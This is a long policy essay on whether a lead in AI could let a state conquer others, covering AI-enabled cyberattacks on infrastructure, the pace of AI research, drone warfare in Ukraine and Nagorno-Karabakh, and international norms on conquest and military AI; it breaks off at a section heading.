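Ordinary weapons did far more harm to Ukraine's power supply than cyberattacks did. Russian missiles and drones knocked out about nine gigawatts of the country's generating capacity in the spring of 2024, and many Ukrainians then had power for only part of the day. Hackers caused a local blackout in October 2022, but missile strikes at the same time did much more damage.

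Several things limited the cyberattacks. The power companies could still work by hand, and Ukraine improved its defences with help from foreign governments and technology companies. In April 2022 Ukraine stopped an attack that officials said would have cut off power to about two million people. Russia may also have preferred to use missiles once the war had begun, and to keep its hackers' access for spying.

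Michael Sulmeyer, a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease this shortage. If he is right, the record of cyberattacks on Ukraine is a poor guide to what a state with thousands of capable AI agents could do. But AI would not have stopped Ukrainian engineers from driving to the substations in 2015 and restoring power by hand.

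The record also leaves out attacks that a state has prepared but not launched. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies said that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies responsibility, and no public evidence shows that the hackers have shut anything down. The harm so far is therefore close to zero, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much damage the hackers could do at the start of a war over Taiwan.

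### From one network to a whole country

A cyberattack could do great harm by succeeding against half its targets, whereas a disarming nuclear strike has to destroy nearly every weapon. But the number of targets makes it difficult to disrupt a large country. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities and 50,000 community water systems, which use many kinds of equipment. In the past, disrupting a single company took months of expert work. AI agents could study thousands of companies at once, and a flaw in software that many companies use would make the attack easier still. A small country with one power company and two phone networks would be much more vulnerable.

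After breaking in, the attacker has to keep the service down. Operators can disconnect their computers and work by hand, as the Ukrainians did, though this is harder where automation has replaced the staff who knew how to do it. Shops can take cash for a while if customers have some. In 2022 a criminal gang attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry, and the government declared a national emergency. The ministry's online tax and customs systems were down for about two months, but officials used paper forms and the country kept functioning.

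The number of simultaneous attacks matters because a country has a limited number of repair crews. Suppose it has 50, and each site takes one crew a day to repair. The crews could repair 100 sites in two days, but 2,000 would take 40 days, or 80 if the phones were also down and the crews could work only half as fast. AI makes it much easier for the attacker to launch more attacks than for the victim to find more engineers. The victim would do better to restore hospitals, waterworks and the main power lines first, and most people might have electricity again well before the last site was repaired.

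Failures also spread from one sector to another. Mobile phone masts typically have batteries for a few hours, petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel, and waterworks need power and deliveries of chemicals. In April 2025, a blackout in Spain and Portugal stopped trains, card payments and much of the phone network. It was not a cyberattack, and nearly everyone had power again by the next morning. Failures can also spread when companies shut systems down as a precaution. After criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down its pipeline for about six days. The pipeline carried nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast.

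Physical damage would last longest. A utility can often restore its software from backups in days or weeks, but a new large transformer can take two years or more to arrive. Cyberattacks can destroy machinery. American researchers wrecked a diesel generator with one in a 2007 experiment, and an attack discovered in 2010 destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. No cyberattack is known to have destroyed heavy equipment across a power grid, where many machines have protection that works independently of the main computers.

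On this evidence, a state with much better AI than its victim could probably black out several regions for hours or days, and disrupt banks, phones or government services for weeks. Keeping a large country without electricity for months would probably require widespread physical damage, or repeated attacks on a victim that could not run its grid by hand. But even a few days of disruption might be enough if the attacker needed only to delay an enemy's military. American forces on their way to defend Taiwan, for example, would depend on civilian ports, railways and power companies.

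Businesses may be making such attacks easier. In a 2026 survey of industrial security by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, 37 per cent of respondents' organisations were using or testing AI to help run their plants. Of the AI systems already in operation, 26 per cent could send data or commands to the control systems, and another 26 per cent of respondents did not know whether theirs could, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026).

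### An advantage that may not last

Richard Danzig, secretary of the navy under President Clinton, thinks the first country to use strong AI in cyberspace will have a "significant but perishable" advantage. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he explains that AI can automate both attacks on software and its defence. That country could repair its own systems before anyone attacked them. It could also hide access in an opponent's systems and deter attacks by threatening to use it. It would have these advantages whether attack or defence proved stronger in the long run. Danzig is sceptical about AGI, and his argument does not depend on it. He worries that the Pentagon is waiting for a breakthrough instead of using the AI it has.

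Such a lead may last only months. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as saying that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the best ones. He expects some of them to have cyber skills like Astra's during 2027. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments suggest that China already has such capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

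Access gained during those months could last much longer than the lead. Volt Typhoon, for example, stayed inside some networks for five years. A victim that later caught up in AI would have to find the intruders as well as fix the flaws that let them in. If the victim started to succeed, the attacker might want to strike before losing access, much as the players in RAND's Cyber Surprise game did.

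A recent discovery shows the choice that a leader faces. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their unreleased models had separately helped them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check who sent them, so a serious weakness could affect banks, governments and infrastructure at once. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. They now plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

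A government that found such a weakness first might keep it secret. Britain read much of Germany's radio traffic during the Second World War because Germany never realised its Enigma cipher was insecure. But two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests a rival could soon do the same. The advantage can also disappear as soon as the victim learns of it and changes its cryptography, though the attacker may still be able to read messages it has already recorded.

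### The case for the defenders

AI that can find a flaw can usually help repair it, and defenders have some advantages over attackers. A software company can search its code before release without having to hide, and one repair can protect every customer. If both sides had equally good AI, attackers might gradually run out of easy targets. According to a US National Academies report summarised in *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* (Galvin, 2026), AI is likely to increase the danger in the near term but could strengthen security in the long run, given investment and coordination.

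A small waterworks may take a long time to strengthen its defences. Only 18 per cent of respondents to the SANS survey were very confident that their industrial security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, and many said they lacked staff with the right skills. Equipment in power stations often stays in use for decades. Amodei thinks an attacker with better AI would get through anyway. If so, a country facing one would have to rely more on measures that work whatever the flaw is, such as separating its networks, keeping backups offline and training staff to work by hand.

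Repairs also take time to reach everyone. Suppose a company releases a repair for software used by all 50,000 of those water systems, and each day a tenth of the remaining unprotected systems install it. After a week 48 per cent would still be exposed, and after a month 4 per cent, or about 2,100 systems. An attacker that needed two months to exploit the flaw would find very few targets left, while one that used AI to do it in a day would find nearly all of them still exposed.

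That is why the NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours rather than days. But updating quickly is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, although no attacker was involved. A power station cannot restart its control computers whenever an update arrives, and may have to wait for planned maintenance. Installing updates faster also gives customers less time to notice a malicious one. In 2020 about 18,000 organisations installed an update from the software company SolarWinds that Russian hackers had tampered with.

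An attacker could exploit this dilemma by revealing many flaws at once, forcing its victim to choose between leaving them open and installing patches that haven't been properly tested. It is probably safest to patch internet-facing systems quickly and take more time over those that control machinery, provided the two really are separate.

### Tests that would help

Mathur reports that the next version of AISI's test will have stronger barriers within the network, and that models will start outside the network in some runs and inside it in others. Adding a security team that fights back would be even more useful, because detection is the obstacle we can judge least well from the current results. If AI attackers still succeeded nearly every time, there would be much stronger reason to fear a national attack.

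Tests of industrial systems should use real control equipment, with its safety devices working and trained staff in the control room. They should measure how long the service stays off as well as whether the attacker gets in. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an exercise of this kind on Plum Island, New York, in 2018. Crews had to restart a small power grid while friendly hackers attacked it. A repeat could have AI agents attack several utilities at once and could cut off the crews' phone service.

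Danzig's argument could be tested in the same way. The attackers would use the newest model, and the defenders would use one that was six months old in some trials and a year old in others.

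## How fast could an AI lead become military power?

A state could use better AI in a cyberattack almost as soon as it finished training it. It would also need weapons, factories to build them and an army that knew how to use them to overrun a country. All of these take time to develop, and its rivals' AI would be improving meanwhile.

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving as well as on how many months the lead lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number measured capability and that it doubled every d months. A country L months ahead would then have AI better by a factor of:

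2^(L/d)

A developer with a six-month lead has AI 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every 12 months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every two months.

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

The middle row is close to an estimate in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

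Military strength does not grow in proportion to the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. AI that completes tasks eight times as long might make no difference on the battlefield, or it might be just good enough to do something new, such as steering a drone without a pilot. Faster progress also gives the leader no extra time to use its advantage.

### How fast AI is improving

The best recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, whose researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up,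 mostly by assisting human researchers rather than replacing them.

The estimate relies on an index of test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

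Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence.

A month earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human edits, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, 30 per cent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091,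 but the difference was not statistically significant. Google's data are consistent with a modest speed-up, and METR's range for Anthropic goes down to 1.3, so the two companies' results conflict less than they seem to.

In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that using AI to help build new models was driving the recent jump in their abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The interview gave no figure for the size of the effect (unwire.hk, 2026, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*). The effect may have grown since October, but Kavukcuoglu also has reasons to make this claim because his company is competing for customers.

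The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, brought its forecasts forward on 10 November, mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

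Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4 per cent. Since the model was so wrong so recently, it could be wrong again, in either direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He adds that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change such dates a lot.

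### How long a lead lasts

Faster research lengthens a lead only if the rival does not speed up too. Pimpale estimates that the United States is seven months ahead of China in AI. If a leader with that margin doubles the speed of its research and the rival continues at the old pace, the rival will be 19 months behind after a year. But if the rival's research also doubles in speed seven months later, once its AI is as good as the leader's was when the leader sped up, the rival will stay seven months behind.

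Even the size of the present gap depends on the test. In autumn 2026 a popular index of AI models adopted a stricter method, with many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. The new method may be fairer, because developers cannot train their models on secret tasks, but it might favour expensive models that few armies could afford to run in large numbers.

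Public tests also exclude models that companies have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when these models are counted. A government that compared only public models might therefore underestimate a rival's lead or fail to see that the rival was falling behind.

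Followers can catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled OpenAI's models. But distillation does not put the follower ahead, and it requires access to the stronger model. A government planning a conquest could deny that access by keeping its best model secret, though the developer would lose sales.

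Spies could get around that secrecy. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the model itself. The recipe may be worth more in the long run, because the thief could use it to train better models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

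Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Moscow details of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. The stolen design saved time, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors to make the plutonium.

A country that stole an AI model would need chips to run it, and the United States tries to restrict access to chips through export controls. The number of chips may matter more than it used to. In an essay for Forethought, James Tillman argues that some models now keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they did in training. He considers a world in which using 100 or 10,000 times as much makes sense. The side with more chips could then get better weapon designs than a rival that had stolen the same model.

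### From designs to factories

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought think AI could transform production as well as research. Their paper *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year with something like today's technology. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. This last stage is the most speculative. Bacteria copy themselves in less than an hour, but nobody has built a machine that copies itself that quickly and can also make products such as tanks.

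A country with a large lead in AI could gain only a small lead in weapons, because its robot factories might not multiply much in the months it is ahead. If two countries' robot factories doubled every year and one country started six months earlier, it would have only 1.4 times as many factories as the other. Even that growth would be very fast for an economy, since the world's now takes more than 20 years to double.

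Davidson's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) suggests that growth might keep accelerating, which would widen a leader's advantage. Suppose that two countries of equal size start on the same growth path six months apart, and that output on this path doubles first in 12 months, then in six, then in three. A year after the leader starts, its output is 1.4 times its rival's, and after 21 months it is 2.8 times. The gap keeps widening until energy, land or minerals run short. One country might therefore come to produce nearly everything in the world without attacking anyone, and then be strong enough to dictate terms.

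It would take years, however. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. To reach 99 per cent, its economy would have to grow about 300-fold relative to the rest of the world's. Even if it doubled every year and no other economy grew, that would take about eight years. Rivals, some of them with nuclear weapons, would see it happening.

The country with the best AI may also not have the best factories. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, more than eight times as many as the United States. In its November 2026 podcast, Forethought treated it as a serious possibility that China would pull ahead on Earth during an industrial explosion, and discussed whether an American lead in space could make up for it. A country that got into space first could claim scarce orbital slots and learn sooner from its mistakes. It might later build with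 material found in space rather than launched from Earth. All this is much further off than a six-month lead in AI.

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that large numbers of people are difficult to coordinate. His argument applies to building factories as well as to reorganising armies. He contrasts such work with finding a new drug, which can take effect almost at once.

Recent American experience supports him. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had fielded only hundreds. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986, and when the army ordered a new plant in November 2024, it expected construction to take until about 2028. AI could speed up the design and the paperwork, but builders would still have to build the plant and test that it was safe.

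Countries can expand production faster in an emergency. American factories made about 2,100 military aircraft in 1939 and more than 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every 11 months on average. They converted car plants and hired millions of new workers, which a country can do only once, and in 1944 output grew by just 12 per cent. This precedent makes a one-year doubling time believable for one industry over a few years, but it is much weaker evidence that a whole economy could grow that fast for a decade.

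Slow production does not necessarily protect the victim. If attacker and victim both need two years to turn better AI into a drone army, an attacker that starts six months earlier still finishes six months earlier. But during those two years the victim could watch the factories being built and prepare countermeasures, using better AI than the attacker had when it designed its drones.

The leader's numerical advantage would also fade. If each side makes 100,000 drones a month once its factories are ready, and the leader's are ready six months earlier, the leader has 600,000 drones before its rival has any. Two years after its first drone, it has 2.4 million against 1.8 million. To use its early advantage, the leader would have to attack in the first few months, with weapons that nobody had used in a war.

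### Drones in two wars

Azerbaijan's 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 is the closest recent case to the conquest by drone that Amodei fears. Azerbaijan flew old, unmanned biplanes over Armenian positions to draw fire and reveal the air defences. It then attacked with Turkish Bayraktar drones and Israeli Harops, which circle over an area and dive into a target. The Armenian side lost more than 200 tanks, several times as many as Azerbaijan. Armenian air defences were mostly old Soviet systems that struggled to detect small, slow aircraft.

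Little of this was autonomous. People flew the Bayraktars remotely and chose their targets, though a Harop can home in on a radar signal by itself. Ground troops, not drones, took the territory. Infantry captured the town of Shusha, whose loss forced the Armenians to accept a ceasefire, after climbing to it on foot, partly in fog that kept drones away. Azerbaijan also had more money, more troops and Turkey's support.

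In Ukraine both sides have drones, and in far greater numbers. By official figures, Ukraine made about 2.2 million in 2024 and roughly 4 million in 2025, a rate of growth that doubles output in about 14 months. Most were small craft costing a few hundred dollars each, which a pilot steers through a camera. Officials planned to make considerably more in 2026. Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025, up from about 11,000 the year before.

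These drones did not produce rapid conquest. Russia took less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. Both armies used drones to watch the land for 10 kilometres or more on each side of the front and hit almost anything that moved, so neither could gather tanks for a breakthrough. Drones also helped Ukraine, which had almost no navy left, drive Russian warships out of the western Black Sea.

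Drones on both sides still need human pilots, as Steckler found, and the most common use of AI is in the last few hundred metres of flight. The pilot picks a target and the drone's software steers to it, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that this guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

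That estimate is the best argument against relying on slow weapons production for protection. An army needs about 670 drones to hit 100 targets at a hit rate of 15 per cent, but only about 130 at 75 per cent. Software that raised the hit rate that much would have the same effect as a fivefold increase in drone production, and an army could load it onto drones it already had, provided they had suitable cameras and chips.

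Advantages in the war in Ukraine have seldom lasted long. In 2024 Russia began to use large numbers of drones controlled through optical fibre, which jamming cannot affect. They helped Russia win the battle in Kursk by cutting the Ukrainian troops' supply roads, but they did not win it the war, and within about a year Ukraine was making many of its own.

Drones favoured the attacker in Nagorno-Karabakh, where only one side used them well, and have mostly favoured the defender in Ukraine, where both do. This fits Fearon's guess that AI will help defenders once both sides have it. A state with a six-month lead would hope to win quickly, as Azerbaijan did, because if the war dragged on its opponent might catch up and the advantage could shift to the defender, as in Ukraine.

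Neither war shows what would happen if drones didn't need pilots. Ukraine and Russia can fly only as many small drones at once as they have trained pilots. If AI removed that limit, an attacker could send tens of thousands at once, more than any existing defence could shoot down. The defender could send as many against the advancing troops. Distance would still be a problem in an attack on Taiwan, because most small drones can fly only 10 or 20 kilometres and the island is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at the nearest point. The attacker would have to carry them across in ships or larger aircraft, which are much easier to find and hit.

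### Signs that a lead was becoming usable force

Preparations on the scale of an industrial explosion would be hard to hide, because new factories and power stations are visible from space and suppliers notice unusually large orders for motors and batteries. But most of these have civilian uses, and a government could truthfully say it was making electric cars. Explosives production is a better sign of military intent, since a country that expanded it as fast as its drone production would probably be arming the drones.

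Progress in autonomy would show up in how armies train. One sign would be an exercise in which a few operators directed hundreds of drones through heavy jamming, against a team trying to stop them. Another would be an army buying many more drones without training more pilots. A staged demonstration would be much weaker evidence, since an army can rehearse one until it works.

Conquest also needs things that have little to do with AI, such as landing ships, fuel, field hospitals and troops or police to run the occupied territory. In January 2022 American officials noticed that Russia was moving blood supplies towards Ukraine, which helped persuade them that its military build-up was more than an exercise. A state might replace some of its soldiers with robots, but it would still have to move, power and repair the robots.

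The AI itself gives fewer signs. A government might take over chips that companies had been using for their customers, or a leading developer might stop releasing its best models. Either could have an innocent explanation, such as a safety problem. A software update for millions of drones already in storage would be the hardest to see. A country worried about a neighbour should therefore count the neighbour's ordinary drones, and find out which could run better software, before the neighbour has it.

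## Would norms and agreements restrain such an adversary?

A country that could conquer its neighbour might still hold back because of how other governments, its own citizens or its own soldiers would react. International norms work largely through these reactions. Some leaders also obey norms because they think the norms are right, but nobody can rely on that when facing a government that has stopped caring about norms.

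### How norms restrain a government

The simplest restraint is reciprocity. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas, and neither used it against the other's troops, partly because each expected the other to respond in kind. Italy had accepted the same international ban on gas as Germany and Britain, but used gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which had none. A country facing an attacker with far better AI would be closer to Ethiopia's position than to Britain's, unless it had nuclear weapons or a strong ally.

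Reputation works more slowly. Others may refuse to trade or form alliances with a government that breaks its word. Patell and Guest point out that this presupposes repeated dealings, in which the others get a chance to punish it. Suppose they can impose a loss of 1 unit a year on the attacker, and the attacker values each year 0.9 times as much as the one before. The total loss is 10 units if they can keep this up for ever, but only 1.9 if the attacker expects to be beyond their reach after two years. A government that believed AI would soon make it dominant might therefore care little about its reputation.

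Citizens may object to a war, but often because of their own side's losses. In a 2017 study, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which 20,000 Americans would die in a ground invasion. Nearly 60 per cent said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city instead, even if it killed two million civilians. An attacker whose drones did most of the fighting would lose few soldiers, so its citizens would have less reason to object.

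Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit refused and the coup collapsed. Refusal is less common than many people think, however. In July 1942, a German police commander in occupied Poland offered his battalion of about 500 men the chance to opt out of a massacre of Jews, and only about a dozen accepted at first, according to the historian Christopher Browning.

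AI would probably weaken this last restraint most, because a drone army needs few people who could refuse to take part. AI companies and their models could refuse instead, but a government can replace them. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

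### Conquest since 1945

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Fifty were eliminated by force, nearly all before the end of the Second World War. Another political scientist, Mark Zacher, found in 2001 that about 80 per cent of territorial wars before 1945 led to land changing hands, compared with 30 per cent of those since.

Dan Altman's work makes the record look less reassuring. In a 2017 article he counted 112 occasions between 1918 and 2016 when a state simply seized territory, and only 13 when public threats made another state give it up. In 2020 he showed that attempts to take whole countries became rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies suggested. The attackers increasingly chose small areas with few people and no garrison, hoping the victim would not fight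 a war over them. Altman concludes that states are avoiding aggression likely to start a war, rather than obeying a norm against taking land.

If he is right, AI could make conquest more tempting just by making it quicker. A drone force that could occupy a province overnight might leave the attacker's neighbour with the same choice that the seizure of an island does today, but with much more at stake.

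Fazal also noticed that since 1945 powerful states have often replaced a foreign government when they might once have annexed the country. The United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, for example, but did not claim any of Iraq. The norm against conquest therefore protects borders better than governments, and an attacker that used AI to install a friendly regime would face less opposition than one that annexed territory.

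Nobody can say how much of the decline in conquest the norm caused, because nuclear weapons, American alliances and trade all appeared or grew in the same decades and also gave states reasons not to invade.

Since 2022, debate has focused on whether the norm against conquest is eroding. Russia holds about a fifth of Ukraine and claims to have annexed five of its regions. In October 2022 the UN General Assembly condemned the latest annexations by 143 votes to 5. In February 2025 a resolution criticising the invasion passed by only 93 votes to 18, with the United States voting against it. The two texts differed, so comparing the votes gives only a rough measure of support for the norm. The United States went further that November, with a peace plan that would have recognised Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as Russian in practice.

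In the 2025 article *Conquest Is Back*, Fazal warned that the norm against conquest was in danger. By then Donald Trump had talked of acquiring Greenland, the Panama Canal and Canada. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial. Later that month, after several European countries had sent small numbers of troops to Greenland, Trump ruled out taking it by force. That may show that the norm still had some effect, or only that the Europeans had made seizing the island riskier.

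In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration that did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, summed up the meeting as "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Putin told reporters that "we will have to come to terms with the realities on the ground".

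A norm that fails to stop an attack can still help the victim afterwards. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council authorised force, and a coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. No coalition has fought for Ukraine, because Russia has nuclear weapons and a veto in the Council, but dozens of governments have sent Ukraine arms or money and imposed sanctions on Russia. The main weakening since 1990 seems to be that the United States, which led the coalition for Kuwait, has become less willing to enforce the norm.

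### A signatory that cheated

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, along with the United States and Britain. Soon after signing it in 1972, Soviet leaders began to expand their biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By the 1980s the programme may have employed as many as 60,000 people. Some Soviet officials justified it by assuming that the Americans were cheating too.

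The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and many Western scientists accepted the story. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Even then the British and American governments raised the matter privately, because they did not want to damage their improving relations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

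An AI-run programme might be even harder to expose. The Soviet programme produced a single informant of Pasechnik's rank in about 16 years, or roughly one per million person-years of work. If AI let 600 people do the same job, and they defected at the same rate, the chance of exposure over 16 years would be about 1 per cent. One defector is a very weak basis for a rate, but a government with fewer accomplices clearly has fewer people who could expose it.

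Inspections help, but they don't guarantee punishment. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons, and their findings made this hard for the government to deny. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018, but Russia blocked action in the Security Council.

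### Rules on military AI in late 2026

The most important AI-specific norm concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia has not made one. Nobody can inspect another country's launch procedures to check compliance, but leaders have their own reason to comply, since few of them want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

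Trump and Xi may have extended it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is an American account of a conversation, not a signed text. Under the quoted wording, a general could still order an invasion and then leave the drones to choose every target.

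The United States launched a broader Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it agree to test military AI, train the people who use it, review its legality and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first version included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons, which the United States removed when it revised the text in November 2023.

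The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), but support for the documents they produce has fallen. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

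| Non-binding commitment | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, Lima, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM document, A Coruña, 2026 | No | No | No |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

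Only the UN talks on autonomous weapons might produce a binding treaty. These weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human approval. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that existing law already requires whoever uses such a weapon to spare civilians. States disagree about whether to add specific bans.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of several formal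 meetings. The conference gave a group of experts two years to draw up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the possibility of a treaty is "still open". The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

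American policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. China's 2022 proposal would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defines them narrowly. Among other things, a weapon must be impossible to stop once started, a feature hardly any army would want. Neither position rules out the drone swarms that worry Amodei.

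Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to check. A drone with a human pilot may differ from an autonomous one only in its software, which an army could change the night before an attack.

### The US–China channel

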